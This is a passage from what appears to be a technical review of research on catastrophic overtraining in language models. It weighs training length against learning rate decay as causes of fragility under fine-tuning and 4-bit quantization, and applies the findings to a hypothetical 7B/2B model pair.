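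The decline that Springer and colleagues call inevitable occurs only if the noise is strong enough. With γ² = 0.01, the threshold falls to 0.1 and all five features are worth learning. With γ² = 0.09, it rises to 0.9 and learning even the second feature does harm.

To model fine-tuning, the theory replaces the noise with a new task that has the same features as the old one but in different strengths. Fine-tuning moves each feature the network has already learned to its new strength and leaves the unlearned ones at zero. Each learned feature then adds an error on the original task equal to the square of the difference between its old and new strengths. The more features the network learns in pretraining, the more fine-tuning can disturb.

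The longer pretraining does net harm only if this error exceeds σ_n², the improvement from learning the feature. In the idealised case, this happens only when the new task more than doubles the feature's strength. For example, if fine-tuning raises a feature from 0.4 to 1.0, the error is 0.36, while the earlier improvement was only 0.16. If fine-tuning instead removes the feature entirely, the error is 0.16, which just cancels the improvement.

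A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights reduces the damage. If the penalty is as strong as the new task's loss, the feature in this example stops halfway to the new target, at 0.7. The error on the old task falls to 0.09, less than the 0.16 gained in pretraining, but the network now misses the new target by 0.3. A small learning rate involves the same trade-off.

The theory gives a plausible mechanism, but unlike this network, real language models are not linear and do not learn a fixed list of independent features in order of strength. The theory also relates harm to what the network has learned rather than to how many tokens it has read.

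### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Researchers had long known of two related problems in networks trained on one thing after another. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities during training on something new. Loss of plasticity is a decline in the ability to learn new things. Springer and colleagues mostly measure forgetting, and their new finding is that longer pretraining can make it more severe. In some cases the fine-tuned model also did worse at the new task, which looks more like a loss of plasticity.

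Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, studied plasticity more directly. They trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated this cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly it learned.

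At first, training on other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese, but with more training every model eventually began to learn it more slowly. This decline started after the first cycle of 40 billion tokens in the 5M and 12M models, but only after the seventh in the 83M model. A model with twice the parameters could train on more tokens before it declined, but not twice as many, so larger models began to decline at a lower ratio of tokens to parameters.

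The team held the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, so learning rate decay cannot explain their result. They also found some loss of plasticity when the languages were mixed throughout training, which is closer to ordinary pretraining. But the effects were small. The 314M model's learning of Vietnamese improved by just over 1.5% before the trend reversed.

*Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) reports a similar problem with a second round of pretraining, in which models that had already trained for very long gained less. These models also had larger gradients, so their loss changed more steeply as their weights moved, which fits with greater sensitivity. The paper found no strong link with the other quantities it examined.

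Plasticity depends on more than training length. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* found that models pretrained with stronger weight decay gained more from fine-tuning, so a worse base model could outperform a better one after fine-tuning.

### Attempts to repeat the result

*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (Patil, Lobacheva et al., 2026) repeated the fine-tuning of OLMo-1B checkpoints on Anthropic-HH and Tulu, with three runs for each setting. With ordinary fine-tuning, performance again fell as pretraining got longer, so the decline was not an accident of one team's fine-tuning. But the checkpoints came from the same pretraining run, so the problem of unequal learning rates remains.

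They then changed how fine-tuning begins. In ordinary fine-tuning, the training objective switches at once from general text to instructions. In "loss smoothing", the model minimises a mixture

(1 − α) × pretraining loss + α × fine-tuning loss

in which α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first part of fine-tuning. With this method, longer pretraining no longer made the fine-tuned models worse, and some improved. The best result of all on Tulu came from the last checkpoint, the most overtrained one. Mixing in a constant share of pretraining text throughout fine-tuning also reduced the decline.

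The fragility of a long-trained model depends partly on how people modify it. Both remedies need pretraining text or a good substitute, and loss smoothing also takes more computation at the start. The developer has the original text, but most people who download a small model do not, and they may not think to use a substitute.

Qi and colleagues provide a more independent test, since they trained their own models. They pretrained 1B models on 20 to 320 billion tokens, each with a complete learning rate schedule. They then trained the models on 50 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, fine-tuned them on 100,000 worked problems, and in some cases applied reinforcement learning. Scored on the most common of 16 answers to each problem, the fine-tuned models solved about 8% of mathematics problems after 20 billion tokens of pretraining, 15% after 80 billion, and 17% after 320 billion.

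On other kinds of reasoning, some scores fell when pretraining increased from 160 to 320 billion tokens. After reinforcement learning, the score for the most common answer fell from 31.6% to 29.9%, and the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts fell from 64.9% to 62.6%. The score for a single answer hardly changed (28.2% and 28.3%). These results give some support to catastrophic overtraining at only 320 tokens per parameter, but the declines are small and depend on the measure.

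In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same rise in sensitivity in models of 20 to 150 million parameters trained on up to 192 billion tokens. The runs were new and used different web text, but the paper shares three authors with the original one. With the standard optimizer, the 60M models forgot more during fine-tuning on code the longer they had been pretrained.

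They also trained the same models with an optimizer that favours flatter (less sharp) solutions. After 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss of the standard model by about 0.5 and that of the flatter model by only 0.1, when both had learned the code equally well. The advantage remained when they compared models with equal pretraining loss. Models trained with the standard optimizer became more fragile on several datasets once their loss fell to around 3.43, while the flatter ones kept improving after fine-tuning.

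Long training alone therefore does not make a model fragile, at least at this size and up to about 3,200 tokens per parameter. Two other papers, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) and *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), propose the learning rate as the explanation for fragility.

Some studies have found no decline. Springer and colleagues cite Isik and colleagues (2024), who found that longer pretraining did not worsen results in models fine-tuned for translation. Springer and colleagues also see no conflict between their own findings and the gains that Liu and colleagues found from training past convergence, which pretraining on web text rarely reaches.

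### What this predicts for the 7B and 2B models

In the example pair, the 2B model trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, ten times as many as the 7B model and 35 times as many per parameter. If models become more sensitive to weight changes as total tokens or tokens per parameter increase, the 2B model should lose more ability than the 7B model from the same change.

The 2B model was trained on about 690 tokens per parameter, well below the 2,500 at which OLMo-1B's performance after instruction tuning began to decline, so it probably has not reached the point where less pretraining would have given a better fine-tuned model. Many released small models are far past that point. Liquid AI's 2.6-billion-parameter model was trained on about 13,000 tokens per parameter, more than any model that Springer and colleagues tested.

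The prediction also assumes that size does not affect sensitivity in some other way. Every experiment that shows the rise compares models of the same size with different amounts of training, so none shows whether a large model with little training is more or less sensitive than a small one with a lot. The theory does not settle this either. Two linear networks of the same width with equal loss have learned the same features, so the same noise would harm them equally, however long each had trained.

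Limited evidence suggests that larger models are no less fragile than smaller ones at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Watts and colleagues trained 20M, 60M and 150M models on about 800 tokens per parameter, and the flatter solutions helped the two larger models more than the smallest. If fragility faded with size, that benefit should have shrunk. Similarly, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that plasticity began to fall at a lower ratio in larger models. But neither finding establishes how fragile a 7B model would be at 20 tokens per parameter, though these studies suggest it would show little fragility of any kind.

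Qi and colleagues compared the closest thing to a matched pair, two models trained with equal computation. One had 1 billion parameters and was trained on 320 billion tokens, and the other had 4 billion parameters and was trained on 80 billion. By the refitted loss formula, the larger model should have started slightly ahead, with a loss 0.43 above the minimum, compared with 0.49 for the smaller model. But after all the later training, the smaller model solved more mathematics problems when each model gave one answer per problem (20.1% against 15.7%), and it did equally well on other reasoning.

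This is the opposite of what the fragility argument predicts, but it is weak evidence. The 4B model also did worse than a 1B model trained on the same 80 billion tokens, and doubling the 4B model's pretraining raised its result from 15.7% to 27.8%. Such a jump suggests that something else was hurting the performance of the 80-billion-token model.

All these experiments measure lost ability, so applying the prediction to safety requires a further assumption. Anthropic collected its HH dataset to train assistants to be helpful and harmless, but Springer and colleagues scored the fine-tuned models on answer quality, general knowledge and reasoning, and did not test whether they refused harmful requests. Qi and colleagues list safety training among the subjects they did not explore.

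In a typical released model, safety training is the first large change to the pretrained weights, and a user's fine-tuning or compression comes later. If long pretraining makes everything in the weights easier to disturb, the safeguards may be easier to disturb too. But if it mainly reduces plasticity, an overtrained model could be slower both to acquire safeguards and to unlearn them.

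## Learning rate decay as a rival explanation

The later OLMo-1B checkpoints had both more training and a lower learning rate than the earlier ones, and some researchers think the low learning rate is the main cause of fragility. If they are right, a small overtrained model need not be fragile if its developer ends pretraining differently.

### Distance and curvature

Both explanations can use the same formula for forgetting. With θ for the weights and L for the pretraining loss, as before, let Δ be the change that fine-tuning or compression makes to the weights. A second-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss after the change:

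L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)ᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

The gradient ∇L(θ) is the slope of the loss at θ, and the Hessian H is a matrix of second derivatives that describes its curvature. After long pretraining the gradient is small, so Watts and colleagues drop the middle term. The forgetting, or rise in pretraining loss, is then

L(θ + Δ) − L(θ) ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ = ½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ

where ‖Δ‖ is the distance the weights move and κ = ΔᵀHΔ / ‖Δ‖² is the curvature in the direction they move.

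If a model has only two weights, with curvature 100 along the first and 1 along the second, moving the first weight by 0.1 raises the loss by ½ × 0.01 × 100 = 0.5. Moving the second by the same distance raises it by only 0.005.

Researchers use "sharpness" for several different summaries of H. The largest eigenvalue, 100 in this example, is the curvature in the steepest direction. The trace, here 101, is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Random noise with variance γ² on every weight raises the expected loss by about ½γ² times the trace, so the noise tests of Springer and colleagues measure something close to the trace. The damage from fine-tuning depends on the direction in which the weights move, and neither summary includes that direction.

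The formula is approximate. When Watts and colleagues fine-tuned 60M models on code, it usually overestimated the loss after fine-tuning. It was accurate for small fine-tuning learning rates but much less so for large ones, and its accuracy fell as pretraining got longer. Curvature therefore sets a rough upper limit on forgetting, and the limit is loosest for the most overtrained models.

H also describes the pretraining loss, so the formula predicts loss of general ability. A similar formula for safeguards would need the curvature of some measure of refusal around the weights after safety training. None of the studies below measured this curvature.

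### The edge of stability

The learning rate could limit curvature because large steps are unstable on a sharply curved loss. If the loss is a simple bowl with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 150, the factor is −0.5, so the weights overshoot the bottom but end up half as far away. With a curvature of 250, the factor is −1.5, so every step moves them further away. Gradient descent is stable only if the curvature is below 2/η, which is 200 here.

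In 2021 Cohen and colleagues found that networks often train at the edge of stability, where sharpness climbs to a limit of about 2/η and then hovers there (η is the learning rate). Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) recount this finding in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* Lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the limit from 200 to 2,000, which lets the weights settle in a much sharper region.

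Cohen and colleagues used the whole training set for every step. Language models instead train on small batches, and mostly with the optimizer Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, give the ceiling for Adam as

(2/η − w) × (1 + β) / (1 − β)

where w is the strength of weight decay and β sets how much momentum the optimizer carries over from earlier steps. With typical values (η = 0.0003, w = 0.1 and β = 0.9) the ceiling is about 127,000, and a tenfold cut in the learning rate raises it to about 1.27 million. These figures refer to curvature after Adam's rescaling, so they do not fit directly into the forgetting formula.

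Researchers have not established that large language models train at this ceiling. Cai and colleagues tested more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs, with models of 43 to 787 million parameters. Many checkpoints were at the edge of stability, but those from runs with small batches were not. After a large enough cut in the learning rate, the ceiling rose and sharpness did not catch up with it, so training stayed off the edge for the rest of the run. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that only part of the classical account holds for Muon, a newer optimizer, in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

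Kalra and colleagues measured how big a training step OLMo-2 7B could take before its loss rose. By this measure, the model's sharpness fell early in training, then rose through the rest of its 4 trillion pretraining tokens and a final stage of 50 billion. The learning rate was falling throughout, so the result fits both explanations. Their small GPT-style models are more informative, because sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant, then rose once decay began. The ceiling is therefore a good reason to expect decay to sharpen a model, though it doesn't predict by how much.

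### How a sharp model forgets

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion link this sharpening to forgetting in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They first fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on Anthropic-HH, running each at several constant learning rates until it overfitted. They then compared the runs at points where they had the same fine-tuning loss, meaning they had learned the new examples equally well. The runs with higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

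Rofin and colleagues also measured how much fine-tuning changed each model's internal features. At every layer, a model represents a token as a long list of numbers, and across many texts these lists vary mainly along a limited set of directions. They found the main directions before and after fine-tuning and took the average angle between the two sets. An angle of zero means the directions did not change. At equal fine-tuning loss, higher learning rates produced larger angles. In Gemma 3, a separate measure of feature change based on sparse autoencoders, a common interpretability tool, agreed almost perfectly with the angles.

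Their explanation is that doubling the size of a step roughly doubles the drift in features but less than doubles the improvement in loss. Suppose a step of size s causes s units of drift and lowers the loss by s − s²/2. One step of size 1 lowers the loss by 0.5 and causes 1 unit of drift. Steps of size 0.2 lower it by 0.18 each, so the same improvement causes only about 0.56 units of drift. In a sharper model, the gains from a larger step diminish sooner, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate. Later OLMo checkpoints did show this pattern.

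To see when models become sharp, Rofin and colleagues added slight random noise to the weights of checkpoints from five models and measured how much the predictions changed. Sharpness rose as the learning rate fell. SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B are the clearest cases because their developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. In both models, sharpness stayed flat until the decay began, then rose steeply. The team also fine-tuned a series of SmolLM3 checkpoints for 500 steps each. Forgetting jumped at the start of the decay phase. The angles jumped at the same point, after staying level over trillions of tokens.

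This is the strongest observational evidence for the learning rate explanation, but developers often change the training data in the final phase too, so decay may not be the only cause.

To test directly whether learning rate decay increases sharpness, Rofin and colleagues took a SmolLM3 checkpoint from before the decay phase and continued training it in two separate runs, each lasting 2,000 steps, or about 4 billion tokens. One run kept the learning rate constant. The other kept it constant for 1,000 steps and then lowered it to zero over the next 1,000. They expected sharpness to rise only in the second run, but it changed similarly in both and, if anything, fell slightly.

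They suggest that the test was too short, or that switching to different web text disturbed the result. Both are plausible, since 4 billion tokens is less than 0.04% of SmolLM3's pretraining. But the result contradicts their main finding, and they accept that they have not shown that decay causes sharpness.

### Pretraining without decay

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues provide better evidence about the cause in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained models from scratch with the same architecture, data and peak learning rate, and varied only the learning rate schedule after warm-up. The rate stayed constant for one model and decayed for six others, along three different curves, to either a tenth of the peak or zero. The team then fine-tuned every model on Tulu-3 instructions, using the fine-tuning learning rate that gave each one its best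 AlpacaEval score.

Each column of the table compares the constant learning rate with the decaying schedule that did best in that column. The score after fine-tuning averages AlpacaEval, MMLU and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Learning rate | Pretraining loss | Base model score | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
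| 1B | 350 billion | Constant | 2.431 | 58.0 | 54.4 |
| 1B | 350 billion | Decaying (best) | 2.360 | 59.7 | 54.1 |
| 8B | 500 billion | Constant | 2.119 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| 8B | 500 billion | Decaying (best) | 1.992 | 67.1 | 53.9 |
| 1B | 2 trillion | Constant | 2.625 | 60.7 | 50.4 |
| 1B | 2 trillion | Decaying (best) | 2.577 | 62.2 | 49.7 |

In each case, the model trained at a constant rate was worse before fine-tuning but better after it. In the last pair, which was heavily overtrained at about 2,000 tokens per parameter, the constant-rate model came first on all three tests after fine-tuning. Average scores followed the same pattern when the team added mid-training, a further round of training on selected data. After 2 trillion tokens of pretraining and 500 billion of mid-training, a constant rate throughout beat the best alternative by 1.4 points.

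These margins are small, and a lead of 0.3 points would mean little by itself. But the constant rate came first in all six settings that Yano and colleagues tried. It did not win on every test; the best decayed models scored about one point higher on MMLU in both of the shorter experiments.

Models whose learning rate had decayed were also two to three times as sharp, measured by the trace of the Hessian. Across the seven 1B models, higher sharpness was associated with lower scores after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.71). Seven models are very few for a correlation, but only their learning rate schedules differed, so decay probably caused the difference in sharpness.

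Skipping decay does not always help. Qi and colleagues' 1B checkpoint, taken while the learning rate was still high, did much worse after fine-tuning than their finished model. However, their later training was much heavier than in Yano and colleagues' basic experiment.

### Flatter models with the same pretraining loss

Watts and colleagues tried to reduce curvature directly with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which cut forgetting on code by 80% in their 60M model. SAM first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It calculates the gradient there, then uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favours regions where the loss stays low even a short distance away. SAM calculates two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

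The SAM models do better at equal pretraining loss, which shows that SAM does not help simply by slowing training down, as early stopping would. The comparison uses a fine-tuning loss that every model could reach and, for each model, the run that reached it with the least forgetting.

That comparison is especially relevant to a matched pair. Its models had the same size and pretraining loss and learned the new task equally well, yet they differed in how much they forgot. Matching two models on capability therefore does not ensure that they are equally fragile, even when they are the same size. The SAM models' loss was less curved in the direction that fine-tuning moved the weights, and smaller weight changes did not explain why these models forgot less.

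Simple changes to the learning rate had similar effects. Shortening the decay phase reduced forgetting, and so did raising the peak, even to 0.003, ten times the value that gave the best base model. Decaying over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but the shortest decay tested, 5%, gave the least forgetting. Developers who choose these settings by pretraining loss alone will tend to produce more fragile models than they need to.

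A short final phase of training can change even a heavily overtrained model. Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B after 4 trillion tokens and trained two copies on another 50 billion, one with the standard optimizer and one with SAM. The learning rate decayed to zero in both. Their average benchmark scores were nearly equal, at 43.2 for the standard copy and 42.9 for the SAM copy.

After fine-tuning on mathematics problems from the MetaMath dataset, the SAM copy lost 31% less of its general ability than the standard copy. The reduction was 22% with a second mathematics dataset and 35% with general instructions, but there was no reduction with MusicPile, a collection of texts about music. After compression to 4 bits, the SAM copy lost 40% less. Most of that advantage came from one test, GSM8K, where the standard copy fell from 44.0% to 21.6% and the SAM copy from 42.5% to 35.2%. Without GSM8K,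 the SAM copy lost only about 17% less.

The two copies had almost the same amount of training and the same learning rate decay, so neither factor can account for the difference. Decay may make a model sharper under the standard optimizer, but a developer can use decay and still avoid some of the damage.

Other methods show smaller or less certain gains. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), sharpness-aware training reduced the rise in perplexity that 4-bit compression caused in Pythia-70M from 11.1% to about 10.4% with the standard optimizer. Another option is to average the weights from several points in training instead of lowering the learning rate. *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) describes a trade-off in which averaging makes the model more robust but gives up some of the latest training progress.

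### Does training length still matter?

In Watts and colleagues' runs with the standard optimizer, curvature in the direction of fine-tuning grew with pretraining length, and so did forgetting. Every model had completed its learning rate schedule, so skipped decay in the shorter runs cannot fully explain why the longer-trained models were more fragile. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) slowed the growth in curvature but did not stop it.

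Two details of the learning rate could still account for part of this growth. First, Watts and colleagues tuned the peak rate for each run, and the best value fell as training got longer, from 0.001 at 200 tokens per parameter to 0.0003 at 3,200 for the 60M model. A lower peak itself increases forgetting, which put the longest runs at a disadvantage. Second, developers usually set the decay phase as a share of the whole run. A decay over the last 20% lasts 2.4 billion tokens in a run of 12 billion and 38 billion in a run of 192 billion. If time spent at a low learning rate makes a model sharp, longer runs will produce sharper models even when every schedule has the same shape.

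Yano and colleagues do not make this comparison, but their results allow a rough check of the effect of longer training without learning rate decay. Between 350 billion and 2 trillion tokens, the base score of the constant-rate 1B model rose from 58.0 to 60.7, but its score after fine-tuning fell from 54.4 to 50.4. The best fine-tuned score among the decayed models fell by about the same amount, from 54.1 to 49.7. Both falls were several times larger than any difference between the schedules. The best fine-tuning learning rate for the constant-rate model also fell, from 0.0003 to 0.0001, as it would if the longer-trained model tolerated only smaller changes.

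This looks like catastrophic overtraining without learning rate decay, but the longer run also used batches four times as large. Its pretraining loss was higher despite the extra text, which suggests that the team measured the two losses on different data. The AlpacaEval scores may also use different reference models. TruthfulQA and MMLU don't use a reference model, and the constant-rate model still declined from 43.4 to 38.7 on TruthfulQA and from 35.9 to 34.5 on MMLU.

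Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found a small loss of plasticity at a constant learning rate, which also suggests that decay is not the whole explanation. But training SmolLM3 on trillions of extra tokens at a constant rate did not make its features drift more in fine-tuning, which favors the decay explanation.

The two causes probably work together. Longer training tends to make the weights more sensitive, and the learning rate and optimizer determine by how much. Decay then removes a limit on this sensitivity, and the damage depends on how long training continues without that limit. To separate the two causes, researchers could take several checkpoints from one long run at a constant learning rate and give each a decay phase of the same length on the same data. If the models then forgot the same amount during fine-tuning, training length would matter little by itself.

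### The schedule in a matched pair

Suppose a developer trains the example pair, a 7B model on 140 billion tokens and a 2B model on 1.4 trillion, with the same peak learning rate and lowers the rate to zero over the last fifth of each run. The decay then lasts for 28 billion tokens in the 7B model and 280 billion in the 2B model. If size makes no difference, the learning rate and training length explanations both predict that the 2B model will be more fragile. If the developer instead lowered the rate over the last 28 billion tokens of both runs, the learning rate explanation would predict little difference, while the training length explanation would still predict a more fragile 2B model.

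However, most developers would not use the same peak rate for both. In Watts and colleagues' tuning, the best peak fell with both longer training and larger model size. With roughly 12 to 16 billion training tokens, it was 0.003 for the 20M model and 0.001 for the two larger ones. The 2B model's longer training and the 7B model's greater size would each lower the best peak, so it is hard to say which model would end up with the lower one.

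Different learning rate schedules could bias the comparison in either direction. If the 7B model is an early checkpoint from a longer run, it has not gone through learning rate decay. It will probably be flatter than the finished 2B model for that reason alone, which would exaggerate the effect of overtraining. If the 2B model is trained at a constant learning rate and the 7B model's learning rate decays to zero, the 7B model may be more fragile.

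But changing the schedule also changes the loss, so the pair may no longer match. Skipping decay raised the pretraining loss of Yano and colleagues' 1B models by 0.048 to 0.071. By the refitted loss formula, limited training text accounts for only about 0.075 of the 2B model's loss, so more text could barely offset such an increase. Even if the increase were only 0.048, the 2B model would need about 22 trillion tokens to match the 7B model again. A final phase of sharpness-aware training would disturb the match much less, since it lowered OLMo-2-1B's average benchmark score by only 0.3 points.

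## Accuracy lost through quantization

A developer can cut a finished model to about a quarter of its size by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This post-training quantization changes every weight slightly without further training, so it tests fairly directly how sensitive the model is to small changes in its weights. Researchers have run this test on well over a thousand checkpoints, and they disagree here too about whether long training or learning rate decay causes the loss of accuracy.

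### Rounding weights to 4 bits

Four bits can represent 16 values, for example the whole numbers from −8 to 7. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic procedure. The program divides each weight by a scale, rounds the result to a whole number, and stores that number. When the model runs, it multiplies the stored number by the scale. A common choice of scale maps the largest weight in a group to 7. If that weight is 0.42, the scale is 0.42 / 7 = 0.06.

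| Original weight | Divided by 0.06 | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.42 | 0 |
| −0.08 | −1.33 | −1 | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| 0.14 | 2.33 | 2 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| −0.29 | −4.83 | −5 | −0.30 | −0.01 |
| 0.20 | 3.33 | 3 | 0.18 | −0.02 |

Rounding changes each weight by at most half a step, which is 0.03 here. With 3 bits the largest stored number is 3, so the step grows to 0.14, and with 2 bits it grows to 0.42.

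A single very large weight can make rounding less accurate for the weights around it. If the first weight were 2.10 instead of 0.42, the step would be 0.30, and both −0.08 and 0.14 would round to zero. Quantization programs therefore give each small group of weights, typically 128, its own scale.

More advanced methods such as GPTQ (Frantar et al., 2022) are designed to preserve each layer's output rather than its individual weights. GPTQ runs sample text through the model to measure which inputs tend to occur together. It rounds some weights, then adjusts the ones it has not yet rounded to offset the error.

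Suppose the inputs to the weights 0.14 and 0.20 are always equal. Simple rounding lowers each weight by 0.02, and the errors add up to −0.04. GPTQ rounds the first weight down to 0.12, then raises the second from 0.20 to 0.22 to compensate. The second weight now rounds to 0.24, so the total error is +0.02.

Some error always remains, and its effect depends on curvature, as in fine-tuning. *QUASAR* (Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approximation, ½ΔᵀHΔ, where Δ represents the rounding errors.

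### Two formulas for the damage

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models of 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and quantized them with GPTQ. Each combination of size and training length was a separate run with a complete learning rate schedule. They found that the added loss closely followed

added loss = C × (D^0.507 / N^0.344) × e^(−P/0.59)

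where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits per weight, and C a constant. By this formula, doubling the training text increases the damage by 42%, and doubling the model's size reduces it by 21%. Each bit removed multiplies the damage by about 5.4. The trend also appeared with AWQ, another popular method, and with simple rounding.

The formula implies that catastrophic overtraining occurs here too. Beyond a certain amount of training text, more text makes the quantized model worse. Kumar and colleagues saw this in their smallest model at low precision. By their fit, each extra bit multiplies that amount by about 5.4, while doubling the model's size raises it by only 27%. At 8 bits, the amount is too large to matter. They estimate that the damage becomes noticeable at around 5 bits in models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter.

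Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, studied larger models without training any. They took 20 checkpoints from each of six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and quantized them to 2, 3 and 4 bits. The latest checkpoints had seen 206 billion tokens. Their formula is

added loss = 0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × P^5.50)

The amount of training text has almost the same effect as in Kumar and colleagues' formula, but model size has a weaker effect. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the damage by 4.9, and going from 3 to 2 multiplies it by 9.3.

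Neither formula depends only on tokens per parameter. Both predict less damage to a large model than to a small one trained on the same amount of text. But if a developer makes a model ten times larger and also trains it on ten times as much text, the ratio stays the same, while the predicted damage rises by 46% in the first formula and doubles in the second.

### Predictions for the example pair

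In the example pair, the 2B model was trained on ten times as much text (1.4 trillion tokens versus 140 billion) and has 3.5 times fewer parameters. Both differences increase its predicted damage from quantization. The constant and the number of bits are the same for both models, so they cancel out of the ratio.

| Formula | Increase from ten times the text | Increase from the smaller size | Damage to 2B model relative to 7B |
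|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 3.2 times | 1.5 times | 4.9 times |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 3.4 times | 1.3 times | 4.4 times |

Under Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, the 2B model would need only 0.53 trillion tokens to match the 7B model, and the ratios would be 3.0 and 2.7.

Ouyang and colleagues' formula predicts that 4-bit quantization would raise the 7B model's loss by about 0.035 and the 2B model's by about 0.157. The two models start with equal loss, so the 2B model's would end up about 0.12 higher, a third of the 0.36 by which each model exceeded the minimum possible loss before quantization. At 3 bits, the increases would be about 0.17 for the 7B model and 0.76 for the 2B model.

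These absolute figures are rough, since 1.4 trillion tokens is about seven times as much text as any Pythia checkpoint was trained on. The formula also averages over three levels of precision. The token counts that Ouyang and colleagues predict for 4-bit models follow a steeper curve, which would raise the ratio for the example pair to about 7.

Kumar and colleagues' experiments come closer to a real matched pair. The loss formula they fitted to their own runs predicts nearly the same loss for a 30M-parameter model trained on 26 billion tokens and a 60M-parameter model trained on 3 billion (0.96 and 0.95 above the minimum). Their quantization formula predicts 3.8 times as much damage to the smaller model. This comparison needs no extrapolation, but the models are tiny, and the larger one was trained on 50 tokens per parameter, so it is not truly undertrained.

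### The objection from the learning rate

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues argue that both formulas largely measure the effect of the learning rate schedule. They quantized hundreds of checkpoints from six open model families, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, and expressed the damage as a percentage increase in loss.

SmolLM3, which was trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens, was again the clearest case. Its 4-bit error rose quickly at the start of training, then hardly changed for the rest of the constant phase, although under either formula it should have more than tripled between 1 and 10 trillion tokens. When the learning rate began to fall, the error rose sharply, far above any earlier level.

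The error of the OLMo 2 models was also linked to the learning rate schedule. It grew gradually while the rate fell slowly, then jumped during a short final phase when the rate fell steeply. Apertus 8B, by contrast, had large, erratic errors from the start, and Amber 7B's error jumped after a brief disturbance in training that the team could not explain. Even in these two models, the error increased as the learning rate fell.

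As with fine-tuning, the final phase of training often introduces new data as well as a lower learning rate. The team therefore trained a 160M model on educational web text at a constant learning rate and branched off decay phases at several points between 12 and 100 billion tokens. After decay, all the versions had similar errors from 4-bit quantization, although the longest run used about eight times as much text as the shortest. This is close to the experiment needed to separate the two causes. The paper describes the length of the decay phase inconsistently, as 1,900 steps and as 10% of the run. If it was 10%, the longer runs also had longer decays, which should have increased their error, so the similar errors would be even more striking.

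They also repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment with 70M and 160M models. With the original cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually over the whole run, the damage from quantization again grew with the amount of training text. With a constant rate and a late decay, the damage grew more slowly in the 70M model and did not grow in the 160M model. This second schedule could also give a lower loss before quantization, so the added robustness did not come from a worse model.

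The peak learning rate also mattered. Models trained at a peak rate of 0.003 degraded less under quantization than models trained at 0.001, even when their losses before quantization were similar. The same pattern appeared in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after 300 billion tokens of training.

In the 160M models, GPTQ moved the weights a shorter distance when the peak learning rate had been low, but did more damage because the loss rose more steeply around those weights. The total curvature of the loss stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose during decay, closely following the quantization error.

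### Averaging instead of decay

A developer can avoid some of this damage by averaging the weights from several recent checkpoints instead of lowering the learning rate. Like learning-rate decay, averaging smooths out the random movement of the weights from step to step. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged checkpoints of a 160M-parameter model trained at a constant learning rate. Before quantization, the averaged model performed worse than versions trained with decay, but after quantization to 3 bits it outperformed all of them.

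Averaging also helped in larger released models. Each final OLMo 2 model, except the smallest, is an average of several copies trained on different selections of data, and it degraded less when quantized than any of its copies did. Averaging late checkpoints of the original OLMo-1B improved the model both before and after quantization.

*Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* shows that, when averaging checkpoints, the best balance between robustness and recent progress depends on the number of bits. In a 125M model, giving every checkpoint nearly equal weight worked best at 2 bits, while favouring recent checkpoints worked best at 4 bits. In a 1.3B model, a well-chosen average had lower perplexity after quantization than models trained with either of two decay schedules, and the advantage was largest at 2 bits.

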